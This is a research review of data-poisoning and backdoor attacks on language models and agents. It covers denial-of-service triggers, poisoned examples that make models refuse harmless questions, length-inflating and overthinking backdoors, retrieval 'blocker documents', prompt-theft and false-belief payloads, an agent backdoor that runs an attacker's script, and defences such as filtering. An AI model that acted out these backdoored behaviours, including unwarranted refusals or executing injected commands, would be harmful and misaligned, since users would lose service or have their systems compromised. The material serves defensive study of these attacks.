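Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, made language models fail whenever a text mentioned a chosen phrase, such as a politician's name, by poisoning the examples used for instruction tuning. Developers often gather these examples from many contributors, and the collection they used encourages anyone to submit them.

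Researchers put a trigger phrase into examples from some of the 756 training tasks and replaced the correct answer with either a random token or the phrase itself. Adding the phrase to questions from 119 other tasks then lowered the models' scores by an average of 20.0 points when the poisoned answers were random tokens, and by 39.3 points when they repeated the phrase. Models trained to repeat the phrase often wrote a single character or stopped at once instead, and their answers averaged two characters, compared with 27 for a clean model.

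Poisoned examples did much more damage when they came from many tasks. When Wan and colleagues took 756 poisoned examples from only two tasks, scores fell by 10.6 points. A clean model lost 8.1 points on the same test, because inserting a name into a question can make the reference answer wrong. When they spread the same number of examples over 36 tasks, scores fell by 43 to 46 points. With two tasks, the model could presumably learn that the name mattered only in those tasks.

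If the trigger is a politician's name, users already type it, so the attacker doesn't have to get it into their conversations. But the more users run into the failure, the sooner the developer will probably hear about it.

### Refusals that sound reasonable

An attacker can hide the failure better by making the model decline politely. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes a method called AutoPoison, in which one language model writes the poison for another. The researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo ordinary questions and asked it to explain why it couldn't answer them. They then paired each question with its excuse and mixed these pairs into a set of 52,000 training examples. These pairs made up 1% to 10% of the set, or 520 to 5,200 examples.

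Models trained on the mixture declined harmless questions that weren't in their training data. When the researchers asked for the largest US state, a model answered that it had no access to real-time information. When they asked how to fix an air conditioner, it replied that it had no access to the device and recommended a technician. A clean model could answer both questions.

A perplexity filter would not find this poison. The tailored excuses had an average perplexity of 3.68, slightly lower than the 3.90 of the genuine answers, so the filter would tend to discard genuine answers first. The researchers also tried putting the same stock apology into every poisoned example. Its perplexity was 8.32. On a measure of how closely an answer relates to its question, the apology scored only 0.04, compared with 0.59 for the tailored excuses and 0.62 for the genuine answers.

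Once the model is in use, refusals are also harder than gibberish to recognise as an attack. Developers want their chatbots to refuse some requests, and the chatbots sometimes refuse the wrong ones, so a user who meets an unreasonable refusal will probably blame an overcautious developer. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, report that Gemini-1.5-pro, though not under attack, declined to answer where the television series *Sex and the City* takes place because the question set off a filter for sexually explicit content. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list both refusing too much and refusing too little among the risks of post-training.

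Shafran and colleagues point out that users also can't check a refusal the way they can check an answer, because "I don't have enough information" contains no facts to look up.

Even researchers find refusals hard to count. Some answers begin with an apology and then give the information anyway. Shafran and colleagues measured how similar each reply was in meaning to a standard refusal, but this didn't clearly separate the questions their attack had blocked from those it hadn't, so they had to use another language model to judge each reply.

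The AutoPoison attack has no trigger, so a developer could still catch it by measuring how often a model refuses to answer a fixed set of harmless questions. A trigger would defeat that check, but neither study combined one with plausible refusals.

### Why long answers cost money

A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token takes a run of the full model. It can process the tokens of a prompt together, so reading a token is cheaper than writing one. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* that Anthropic typically charges five times as much for an output token as for an input token.

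Suppose each input token costs one unit and each output token costs five. A 500-token request with a 500-token answer then costs 3,000 units. If the answer runs to 16,384 tokens, the total is 82,420 units, about 27 times as much. The user pays the difference if the provider charges by the token, and the provider pays it if the user has a flat subscription.

Long answers can also delay other users. Several users share a machine's memory and processors, so a request that runs for thousands of tokens uses capacity that other requests are waiting for. One such answer makes little difference in a large data centre, but it could matter on a small company's only server.

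### One example in ten

An attacker might ask a model for an enormous answer. In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried this on seven models with 125 requests, such as to repeat a word or count up to 16,000. The answers averaged less than 2,000 tokens, because most models refused or stopped early. The researchers traced the limit to fine-tuning, since a model tends not to write anything much longer than the longest answer in its fine-tuning data.

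A single longer example can therefore raise the limit. OpenAI lets customers fine-tune its models on as few as ten examples. Gao and colleagues supplied nine ordinary examples and one in which the answer repeated a word up to the 16,384-token maximum, at a cost of less than $1. They asked the fine-tuned GPT-4o to repeat things in 100 different ways, and every answer ran to the maximum, however many repetitions they requested. Answers from a version fine-tuned on ten ordinary examples averaged 489 tokens. On ordinary requests, the two versions wrote answers of similar length and equal quality.

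The single poisoned example made up 10% of the examples and probably most of the text, since the other nine would have had to average more than 1,800 tokens for their combined length to match. The effect was narrow, as answers to requests to count, write a long article or produce source code were no longer than before.

It is also unclear who the victim would be. In Gao and colleagues' scenario, the attacker fine-tunes a model, offers it to the public through OpenAI's store for customised chatbots, and then sends it requests to repeat words. Ordinary users rarely make such requests. The researchers measured the attack by the length of the answers, so they didn't show that anyone else would have to wait.

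Gao and colleagues also built hidden triggers into four models that anyone can download. In this attack, the attacker trains the model and then publishes it. Training answers normally end with a special marker that teaches the model when to stop. They added a trigger phrase to 1% of the examples and deleted the marker from the answers in those examples. Deleting the marker alone had little effect on three of the four models. When they also replaced the answers with repetition or counting, the triggered models wrote between about 3,000 and 9,700 tokens on average.

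The strongest version changed the training procedure as well. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives the stop marker at position $i$ of a poisoned answer with $K$ tokens, the attacker adds

$$\frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \ln p_i$$

to the usual loss, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the effect. This term gets smaller as the marker becomes less probable, so training teaches the model not to stop. Triggered answers then averaged between 13,658 and 16,384 tokens, while answers without the trigger stayed close to their normal length. Someone who can only contribute data can't use this version, because it requires control of the training code.

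### Longer answers that are still correct

Endless repetition is about as easy to notice as gibberish. More recent attacks keep the answer correct but make it needlessly long.

Li and colleagues attacked models that write summaries. They took 2% of the training examples that asked for a brief summary, changed the wording of the request and supplied a long summary. In one version, the trigger was a neutral phrase in front of the request, which made summaries of legal cases 6.2 to 7.3 times as long and summaries of news articles 1.6 to 2.3 times as long. The same phrase changed the length of a clean model's summaries by less than 7%. Another language model rated the long summaries as at least as relevant and consistent as the short ones, so a reader would notice nothing wrong except the length.

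In another version, the trigger was a common way of asking for brevity. The poisoned models also wrote long summaries when the request used a synonym. Clean models did this too, though less, so part of the effect presumably comes from training that covered only one way of asking for a short summary. An honest user who wants a short summary could set off this attack by accident and would pay for the extra tokens.

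Extra text can be less visible in a reasoning model, because the model works through the problem in a written chain of thought before it answers, and many users read only the answer. In *BadThink*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a language model write long passages of plausible padding, score them for fluency and relevance, and improve them over several rounds. They put the best passage before the genuine reasoning in each poisoned example. Because the genuine reasoning still follows the padding, the model still tends to reach the right answer.

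With the trigger present, the chain of thought on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, could become more than 17 times as long. But Liu and colleagues poisoned between 10% and 40% of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a stranger could normally add to someone else's dataset. They assume an attacker who poisons a public dataset or works inside a company that fine-tunes models for others.

In *BadReasoner*, Yi, Fei and colleagues (2025) let the attacker adjust how long the model reasons. The trigger is a keyword that the attacker can repeat, and each repetition prompts the model to recheck its reasoning once more. They trained the model on correct solutions to which another model had added one or two rounds of checking. With two repetitions, the five poisoned models used about three to six times as many tokens as clean models on the same prompts (calculated from the paper's results).

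Some of this extra thinking was useful. On MATH-500, two repetitions of the trigger made the poisoned models write three to four times as much, but also raised their accuracy by 19 to 30 percentage points. The fine-tuning data probably explains the gain in accuracy. Most of its solutions had fewer than 500 tokens, whereas reasoning models can normally think for thousands. The fine-tuning may have taught the models to think too little, and the trigger may have restored some of what they had lost. The extra thinking was closer to pure waste on GSM8K, a set of easier problems, where the two largest models used about three times as many tokens with almost no change in accuracy.

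It is debatable whether making a model give long but correct answers is an availability attack, because users still get what they asked for. The attack wastes time and money, but it denies service only if the delay or the bill becomes bad enough that someone stops using the model.

### Agents that get stuck

An agent uses a model to operate tools, such as a command line or a web browser. It can get stuck without writing much text, because a single bad command may be enough. Gao and colleagues planted backdoors in three kinds of agent:

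- A coding agent wrote a program that never finished. With 1% of the training examples poisoned, the trigger worked every time on two models and two sets of programming problems.
- An agent that operates a computer gave a command that made the machine wait for a very long time. This worked on 90% of attempts with a model of 7 billion parameters and on all attempts with one of 13 billion.
- A shopping agent chose a product with a broken purchase button and kept trying to buy it. This worked on 97% of attempts with the smaller model and on all of them with the larger one.

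Attacking the computer and shopping agents took much more poison, 20% of their training examples. The shopping attack also requires the attacker to list the fake product on the site beforehand. Without the trigger, all three kinds of agent performed about as well as clean ones.

A time limit would stop an unfinished program or an excessively long wait, but the user still wouldn't get what they asked for. A shopping agent that keeps clicking is harder to cut off automatically, since each click is an ordinary action that finishes normally.

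### Blocking an answer with a document

An attacker may be able to stop a language model from answering without changing the model itself. Many systems answer questions using documents retrieved from a collection, and outsiders can add to that collection if it contains reviews, web pages or customer feedback. Shafran and colleagues showed that one added document can stop such a system from answering a particular question. Some researchers also call this poisoning, although the model's training data is unchanged.

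They call the added text a blocker document, and it has two parts. The first is a copy of the question, which makes the search rank the document highly. In their tests, the search retrieved the blocker for its own question more than 97% of the time and never for any other question. The second part makes the model decline to answer, even though most of the other documents it is given are genuine.

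The researchers tried three ways of writing the second part. The simplest was an instruction to ignore the other documents and refuse. This blocked up to 90% of questions on some models and as few as 5% on others. It fails on any model that has learned not to follow instructions in retrieved text. They also asked GPT-4-Turbo to write a passage that would lead to a refusal, but this usually worked less well.

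Their own method contains no instruction. It starts with 50 meaningless tokens and improves them by trial and error:

1. Pick one of the 50 positions at random.
2. Try 32 different tokens there, and ask the system the question with each version of the document in its collection.
3. Keep the version whose reply is closest in meaning to a refusal.
4. Repeat until the system declines, or give up after 1,000 rounds at most.

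The attack blocked between 28% and 73% of questions across six open models and two collections of documents. Each blocker took 160 rounds on average to make, so the attacker had to ask the system the same question about 5,000 times (calculated from the attack's settings). A commercial service might well notice so many repeated questions.

In some of these tests, the researchers tried to make the model refuse on the ground that its answer might encourage harm. When a blocker of this kind succeeds, the model treats a harmless question as dangerous. The dictionary attack caused the same kind of false alarm in SpamBayes, but a blocker affects one question at a time. These blockers succeeded on 31% to 73% of questions. Shafran and colleagues also found that models with higher scores on a standard set of safety tests tended to be easier to block. They suggest that this is partly because models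 score higher on those tests when they are reluctant to answer.

The attacker must also know the exact wording of the question and be able to keep editing the document. Blockers made for one open model worked on another at most 19% of the time. Blockers built directly against commercial models blocked three of ten questions on GPT-4o mini, one of ten on GPT-4o and three of ten on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Ten questions are too few for a reliable rate, and all of these models date from 2024, so current systems may be more or less vulnerable.

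Attackers can also slow a model down through the documents it retrieves. Liu and colleagues describe OverThink, a 2025 attack by Kumar and colleagues that hides difficult puzzles, such as Sudoku, in pages a reasoning model might retrieve, so that the model works on the puzzle as well as the user's question. Liu and colleagues call the attack brittle and easy to neutralise, and Yi and colleagues argue that its irrelevant content makes it detectable. Both teams were presenting a backdoor as the better alternative, so they had a reason to stress these weaknesses. Still, a Sudoku in a page about mortgages does seem easier to spot than a change in a model's parameters.

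### What does poisoning add?

*A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (Xu and Parhi, 2025) puts denial of service in a different category from attacks on training. This classification fits a blocker document, but several of the attacks above begin in the training data. The table compares the attacks' requirements and effects.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Who sets it off | What the victim loses |
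|---|---|---|---|
| Near-empty answers | As few as 100 training examples | Anyone who mentions the phrase | Answers on that subject |
| Plausible refusals | 520 to 5,200 of 52,000 training examples | Anyone | Answers to some ordinary questions |
| Endless repetition | Less than $1 and access to a fine-tuning service | Someone who asks for repetition | Up to 16,384 tokens of computing per request |
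| Long summaries | 2% of the examples that ask for brevity | Ordinary users, if the trigger is a common word | Payment for several times as many tokens |
| Overlong reasoning | 10% to 40% of the fine-tuning data, or control of a published model | Mostly the attacker | Several times the computing per answer |
| Blocker document | One document and about 5,000 trial questions | Anyone who asks that question | One answer |

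Poisoning adds little if the attacker has to send the trigger. A trigger that makes a model think 17 times as long does roughly as much damage as 17 ordinary requests, and anyone who can send one request can usually send 17. The trigger helps mainly when a service limits the number of requests but not the number of tokens, or when the attacker wants to avoid the attention a flood of requests would attract. Honest users will hardly ever set off the backdoor, because Liu and colleagues deliberately chose unusual wording for their triggers.

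Poisoning gives an attacker more when honest users trigger the attack themselves, for example because the trigger is a politician's name or a common way of asking for a short summary. The attacker then never has to contact the service, so there is no suspicious account to block. Poisoning also does wider damage than a blocker document, which affects one question in one collection and stops working when an administrator deletes it. Companies that build products on a poisoned model can't fix it by deleting a document. Wan and colleagues describe a widely used model as a single point of failure, because any fault in it spreads to the many products built on it.

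A poisoner can't control when the attack takes effect or practise it beforehand. After poisoning a shared dataset, they have to wait for a developer to use it, and they may never find out whether the examples survived filtering. Someone who writes a blocker document can watch the system's replies and revise the text until it works. A restaurant owner who wants to keep bad reviews out of an automatic summary would have little reason to poison a model, because posting one document on the review site takes less work and has an effect sooner. Poisoning makes more sense for someone who wants many different products to fail on the same subject and can wait.

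## What does a gibberish backdoor tell us about more harmful ones?

The finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor comes from experiments in which models learned to write random text. An attacker would probably prefer a model that leaked private data or ran a program on someone's computer. Researchers have tested a few backdoors of that kind, and so far 250 documents don't seem to be enough to plant them.

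### Why researchers chose gibberish

Anthropic gives two reasons for choosing a backdoor that produces gibberish. Gibberish is easy to measure, because perplexity rises sharply when it appears. The researchers could also test for it right after pretraining, without any fine-tuning. To measure a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, they would first have had to fine-tune the model to write code.

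Souly and colleagues describe a similar problem with jailbreak backdoors, which make a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. A pretrained model hasn't learned to refuse yet, so when given the beginning of some harmful instructions, it continues them with or without a trigger. The backdoor makes a visible difference only after post-training has taught the model to refuse. The team would have had to finish every pretraining run and post-train the model before they could tell whether the poison had worked. With gibberish, they could check at regular intervals during pretraining.

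Scores for harmful compliance also depend on how capable the model is. A small model might score low because the backdoor failed, or because it tried to help with the harmful request but wrote something useless. Writing gibberish takes no ability, so researchers can use a gibberish backdoor to compare small and large models more fairly.

Anthropic calls the behaviour low-stakes. That makes the experiment safer to run and publish, since a criminal would have little use for a stolen copy of one of the 72 models. Souly and colleagues still withheld code and data that might help an attacker, and they say in their ethics statement that they had not demonstrated a complete attack.

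People too easily apply results from a harmless payload to harmful ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, which announced the study, mentions backdoors that make a model pass on sensitive data, although the study didn't test any. Anthropic's article also opens with data theft as an example, but later warns that earlier researchers had found it harder to backdoor code or bypass a model's safety training than to cause denial of service.

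### Stolen prompts and false beliefs

Zhang and colleagues tested three other payloads alongside gibberish in 2024, each at 0.1% of the pretraining data and with the same post-training.

One of these payloads was prompt theft. A company that builds a product on a language model usually gives the model hidden instructions, which may contain private information. In the poisoned chats, an assistant repeated the user's entire message when the trigger followed it. To measure the theft, the team found the longest sequence of tokens that appeared in the same order in both the prompt and the answer, then divided its length by the length of the prompt. For comparison, they asked clean models to reveal their prompts, using a request written by earlier researchers. In the 604-million-parameter model, the backdoor leaked slightly less than this request did. It leaked more in the larger models, and its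 advantage grew when the attacker could try several times.

Souly and colleagues put prompt theft in the same "trivial" group as gibberish, because in both cases the trigger makes the model's range of likely outputs collapse. But copying a prompt requires particular words in a particular order. The prompt-theft backdoor survived post-training, which suggests that a backdoor can last even when its payload tolerates fewer errors than gibberish does. However, the measure gave credit for partial copies, which made success easier.

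Another payload changed what the model claimed about the world. Zhang and colleagues chose 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, then wrote chats that always favoured one side of each, such as HP printers over Epson printers. This attack had no trigger, so it could affect anyone who asked about the subject. After post-training, the poisoned models favoured the attacker's side more often than clean models did on questions that weren't in the poisoned data. One 7-billion-parameter model wrote that Texas was slightly smaller than California.

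For most of this test, the researchers compared the probabilities of two ready-made answers, so they didn't show how often a model would give the false answer on its own. But the dose of poison for each belief was not especially large. If the researchers divided 100 million poisoned tokens evenly among 100 comparisons, each received about a million, which is also the smallest dose at which the gibberish attack clearly worked in the same study.

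The jailbreak payload was the only one that didn't measurably survive. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ordinary safety training overwrote the backdoor, though they suggest that their models, which had only a fraction of the usual pretraining, may have been too weak to learn it. They contrast this with a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, in which backdoors survived safety training. Those backdoors came from fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data rather than from pretraining.

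Another likely reason for the failure is that the harmful requests in the poison came from the same public collection of conversations as the preferred answers used in safety training. Post-training therefore taught the model to do the opposite of the payload on very similar requests. As far as the paper describes the data, post-training did not specifically train the model against repeating a prompt or preferring HP printers.

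The team tested only gibberish at lower doses, because it was their most potent attack. Later writers have not always distinguished between the payloads. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a paper on backdoors that make fine-tuned models comply, cites the 2024 study as evidence that jailbreaking, prompt theft and denial of service can survive post-training at doses of 0.01% to 0.1%. But that study's jailbreak didn't measurably survive at 0.1%, and the team didn't test prompt theft at 0.01%.

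### From English to German

Souly and colleagues also wanted a payload they could measure during pretraining that would change a model's output in a specific way instead of turning it into gibberish. They chose a switch from English to German, which requires the model to continue the text sensibly in another language. This is harder than producing noise, and anyone can check the result objectively.

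To save money, they resumed the pretraining of an existing model instead of training new ones. They used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had published copies from different stages of training. In the poisoned text, English turned into German after the trigger. The team varied the share of poison between 0.1% and 5%, and again the number of poisoned examples predicted success much better than the share did.

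That number may be larger than for gibberish. In one test, the team trained Pythia on batches made up entirely of poison, starting from three stages of pretraining. Four batches produced a high success rate at every stage. Each batch held 1,024 examples, so this took about 4,100, or 16 times the 250 for gibberish. The comparison overstates how many examples the German payload needs, because packing poison into a few batches makes it less efficient. The researchers don't give an equivalent minimum for scattered examples.

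The team continued pretraining three models on clean data for at least 1,700 steps to see how the backdoor faded. Each had been poisoned with a different mixture, and the trigger worked nearly every time in all three at the start. All three lost some of the behaviour, but in different patterns. In one model the success rate fell faster than in another at first, but was higher after 3,000 steps. The team declined to draw conclusions about what makes a backdoor last. The 1,700 steps are only about 1% of Pythia's full pretraining run, so poison that a model sees early could have far longer to fade.

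Clean training can also help an attacker by making the backdoor harder to discover by accident. Some poisoned models initially switched to German after strings that merely resembled the trigger. These false alarms quickly became rare as clean pretraining continued, while the real trigger lost its effect more slowly.

The simulated alignment training weakened the backdoor much more and needed few examples. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 German questions with English answers brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%. As with the jailbreak payload, this training directly opposed what the backdoor did.

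They did succeed with a jailbreak payload when they poisoned fine-tuning instead of pretraining. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the attack's success again depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on the amount of clean data.

### An agent that runs an attacker's script

Hu and colleagues tried to plant a much more harmful payload in their agents, a command that downloads and runs a script from an attacker's server. The attacker can replace the script at any time without changing the command, so the same backdoor could steal files one week and delete them the next.

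The models had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and used the design of Qwen3, a family of openly available models. Each was trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. Post-training used only clean data. It started with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, followed by reinforcement learning that rewarded the model when its commands completed a task correctly.

The team compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a company's name. The team tested this with invented paths that included Anthropic's name. Such a path might already exist on the company's computers, so an employee could set off the backdoor without the attacker doing anything further.

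The table shows how often the finished agents produced the attacker's command when the poison contained a prose statement of the backdoor's rule. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Model size (parameters) | File path, single try | File path, at least one of 32 tries | Rare string, single try | Rare string, at least one of 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
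| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the figures for 32 tries, because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. But all 32 tries used the same prompt, whereas an agent in real use receives different ones. The single-try rate is more useful for that situation. If each of 32 unrelated requests had a 1.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be

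$$1 - (1 - 0.018)^{32} \approx 44\%.$$

The 10.5% figure is lower because the successes were concentrated in a few prompts, on which the agent produced the command about one time in six. Both calculations use the paper's averages.

A gibberish backdoor that worked 1.8% of the time would do little harm, since a user who received nonsense could ask again. A backdoor that runs an attacker's script may compromise the computer the first time it works, so the same rate could still be dangerous.

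The gap between the two triggers comes partly from the requests they appeared in. The file paths appeared in requests to set up a system, and the example that Hu and colleagues print asks for a remote setup script, so downloading and running a script is a natural response. The rare string came with unrelated tasks, such as checking when some files had last changed, and the team had removed any tasks that involved downloading or installing something.

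The poison certainly caused the models to produce the attacker's command, because models trained without it never did so in any test. But the paper's controls don't include the same setup requests with an unrelated file path, so it is unclear how much of the 92.7% depends on the company's name in the path and how much on the kind of request.

Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. On shell tasks without the rare string, the finished agents produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of samples.

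### Why stating a rule worked better than demonstrating it

Prose descriptions of the backdoor worked better than simulated conversations, whether the trigger was the file path or the rare string. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the prose descriptions succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with the file path, compared with 3.2% for the conversations.

Hu and colleagues' explanation is that post-training overwrites a conversational habit more easily than a learned fact. This depends on the clean data, which shows the agent how to use its tools and follow instructions but doesn't contradict the supposed fact, so the agent can still apply that fact when it chooses a command. Earlier researchers found something similar in fine-tuning, where a model trained on many documents stating a false fact may later act on it.

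This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out another explanation. The simulated conversations used 32 public formats, none of which matched the finished agent's format. Hu and colleagues tested every model in the agent's format, and the conversation version of the backdoor hardly ever worked there, even straight after pretraining. So the backdoor may never have carried over to the new format, leaving post-training nothing to overwrite. The prose documents also came in 50 writing styles and the conversations in only 20, and the extra variety in the prose could have helped the model generalise.

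The most effective kind of poison seems to depend on the payload. In 2024, simulated conversations were enough to make models produce gibberish or leak their prompts. If researchers had relied on those results and tested only conversations, they would have concluded that a backdoor in pretraining data poses little danger to agents.

### Smaller doses

The 0.1% dose came to 100 million tokens, or about 500,000 short documents. Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller doses, using the prose format. The next table gives the share of prompts with at least one success in 32 tries, for the rare string after all post-training. Each figure comes from a single run. Larger models trained on more text.

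| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | Not tested |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | Not tested | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

With file paths as the trigger, 250 documents also produced no successes at any of the three model sizes, and 2,500 produced none at the two smaller ones.

Hu and colleagues stress that the attack still worked in the largest model at 2,500 documents, which was 0.0005% of its training data, but the single-try success rate was only 0.07%, or about one in 1,400. The rate was slightly lower in the same model with 20 times as much poison, which the team attributes to chance. The row for 50,000 documents is just as erratic, so we can't tell from these runs whether the number of documents matters more than their share of the training data for this payload, as it does for gibberish.

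The poisoned documents were also short, averaging about 200 tokens compared with 1,680 in the gibberish experiments. The 2,500 documents therefore contained roughly 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the 250 documents that reliably produced gibberish. With a similar number of poisoned tokens, the gibberish payload worked in every model, while the other payload worked about once in 1,400 tries. Post-training may explain part of the difference, since the agents had gone through it and the models in the larger gibberish study had not.

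### A lower bound or a poor proxy?

The gibberish results could serve as a lower bound on the poison needed for more harmful backdoors. If noise is about the easiest output for a model to learn, a more complicated payload should need at least as much poison. An attacker who can't place enough documents to cause gibberish would then probably fail at anything worse. The failed jailbreak and the weak results at 2,500 documents both fit this view.

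But the bound applies only to the kinds of poison that researchers have tried. Changing the format greatly affected the command payload, and nobody has searched for the most efficient way to plant gibberish, so the true minimum could be lower than the published one.

It also covers only how easily a model learns the payload, but an attacker first has to get the documents into the training data. Zhang and colleagues expect that perplexity filters might catch gibberish poison, whereas documents for prompt theft or false beliefs are ordinary English and would probably pass most filters. Hu and colleagues make a similar point about their prose documents. Thousands of plausible pages might be easier to get through a filter than 250 pages of random characters.

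Researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it straight after pretraining, but the case against using it as a proxy is strongest at that stage. With the rare string, the 32-try success rate of Hu and colleagues' largest model rose from 0.4% before supervised fine-tuning to 13.1% after it. With file paths, the average rose from 30.2% to 92.0%, but the three runs ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% before fine-tuning. The team's explanation is that a pretrained model hasn't yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and gives commands. Someone who tested only the pretrained model for this backdoor could easily have concluded that the poisoning had failed.

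The complexity of a payload doesn't predict well whether it survives, either. Copying a prompt and running a particular command both require exact output, and both survived to some extent. Switching to German requires much less precision, but a hundred examples of the opposite behaviour greatly weakened it. Whether post-training contradicts the payload seems to matter at least as much as complexity. That would make jailbreaks unusually difficult to plant through pretraining, because developers work so hard to teach models to refuse. Post-training would protect less against harmful behaviour that developers haven't thought to train against. This pattern comes from a few small studies with different methods, and nobody has tested it directly.

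Extra clean data does little to dilute a backdoor, and this is the result that transfers best from gibberish to other backdoors. It held for gibberish, for the switch to German and for jailbreaks planted through fine-tuning. There is much less evidence that the figure of 250 documents applies beyond gibberish.

Even the agent experiment used a simple payload, the same command every time. Hu and colleagues say they haven't shown whether poison can teach a model to adapt its attack to the system it is working on, such as by adding a different hidden flaw to each program it edits. They consider this especially worrying because so many people now use coding agents. Such an attack would also be much harder to measure, because a researcher would have to find a new flaw in every program instead of searching for one known command.

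A fixed command also gives a defender something to look for. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they run, for example by requiring a person to approve risky commands, than to remove every poisoned document. If that check stops the attacker's script, the attack has failed. Checking a chatbot's output for gibberish works less well, because blocking the gibberish still leaves the user without an answer.

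## Can a denial-of-service backdoor be found, removed or contained?

A developer can try to stop a denial-of-service backdoor before anyone uses the model, either by filtering the training data or by scanning and retraining the finished model. Random text is probably the easiest kind of poison to filter out. But if a gibberish backdoor gets into the model, it lacks some of the signs that most scanners look for.

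### Filtering the training data

A perplexity filter scores each document with a small language model and discards the most improbable ones. The poison that Souly and colleagues used should have extremely high perplexity. Suppose ordinary text has an average loss of 3 per token and random tokens have a loss of 11. A document with 150 ordinary tokens and 650 random ones then averages 9.5, a perplexity of about 13,000, compared with about 20 for ordinary text.

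An attacker could hide the noise in a longer page. By the same illustrative figures, a page of 400 random tokens among 1,600 ordinary ones has a perplexity of only about 100, and many legitimate pages, such as parts lists, might score that high. A filter that scored each passage separately would still find the noise.

Zhang and colleagues point out that how well a perplexity filter works also depends on where the attacker puts the gibberish. The developers of OLMo's training data, for example, didn't filter Wikipedia articles for toxicity. If a developer also exempted a trusted site from a perplexity filter, poison on that site would get through. Souly and colleagues mention that strange text is common in real data and causes false alarms. Neither team measured how much of its own poison a filter would remove.

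An imperfect filter can still work. Removing 60% of the 250 poisoned documents would have stopped that attack, because it would have left 100, which failed at every model size. The attacker could respond by posting more, but would need about 25,000 documents to get 250 past a filter that catches 99%.

Deduplication helps much less. Each poisoned document has its own opening and random text, so the documents share only the trigger. A developer could look for rare strings that recur in unrelated documents, but product codes and usernames also recur this way. Limiting each website's share of the corpus wouldn't help either, because 250 documents are a negligible share of the corpus. Limiting the number of pages from each little-known site would at least force the attacker to use more sites.

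Poisoned refusals are much harder to filter, because excuses like AutoPoison's are as fluent as genuine answers. Searching for apologies would find some of them, but also refusals that the developer wants the model to learn. A reviewer can only tell the two apart by deciding whether each request should have been answered. A language model could do this for 52,000 fine-tuning examples, but hardly for a web corpus.

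### Poison that looks like ordinary answers

Even a reviewer who knows about the attack and reads every example may miss the poison. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a language model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer ordinary questions concisely. They deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the target, then every answer in which another model detected any sympathy for it. The remaining examples look harmless, such as one that converts 15 degrees Celsius to 59 degrees Fahrenheit. Models trained on them still began to name the target when asked about their favourite things.

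The researchers then gave a filtering model a full description of the attack, including its target. The model flagged 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned examples, which is no better than the false-alarm rate of a similar filter on clean data. Simpler filters had caught 100% of a conventional backdoor dataset, in which the trigger was an odd word.

The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the target after training. Models trained on clean data almost never did.

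| Target | After random deletion of 10% of examples | After filtering by the informed model | After another model reworded every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| Ronald Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

Rewording more than halved the effect for three of the four targets, though Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal. On the larger GPT-4.1, rewording lowered the rate by 6 to 25 percentage points. They count 11 defences that the attack survived, apparently including the random deletion. None of the 11 worked reliably, although one, a classifier trained on actual samples of the poison, did stop the attack when the target was Stalin.

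The attack differs greatly from a denial-of-service backdoor planted in web text. It uses fine-tuning to make a model express a favourable opinion, and in most tests every training example was poisoned. Its success also depended on the percentage of examples that were poisoned. Training on 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000, so a developer could dilute the poison with clean data. Even the version with a trigger used 25,000 poisoned examples out of 50,000.

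A reluctance to answer might spread in the same way if an attacker told the first model to be unhelpful and then removed every visible refusal. Nobody seems to have tried this. Gibberish seems less likely to spread this way, because it is hard to imagine a correct temperature conversion containing a subtle hint of random text. But there may be other ways to hide it. Souly and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Bouaziz and colleagues that optimises training text so that a model learns a secret response to a secret prompt, even though neither appears in the data.

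### Why testing each document fails

Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), the 2008 defence that tested each message by training small filters with and without it, doesn't carry over to language models. The obvious obstacle is the amount of computation. At 1,000 tokens per document, the training data of the 13-billion-parameter model would contain 260 million documents, and each would need at least one separate training run.

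Testing documents on small models would take less compute, but it probably wouldn't detect anything. A single dictionary message visibly damaged a small spam filter, whereas even 100 gibberish documents failed to plant a backdoor. A developer who tested 250 poisoned documents one at a time would therefore find that each one appeared harmless.

Testing training examples in large groups wouldn't expose the backdoor, because a test model that had learned it would still do as well as a clean one on a validation set without the trigger. RONI missed the focused attack for the same reason. A developer who knew the trigger could add it to the validation set, but could instead search the corpus for it directly.

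### Scanning the finished model

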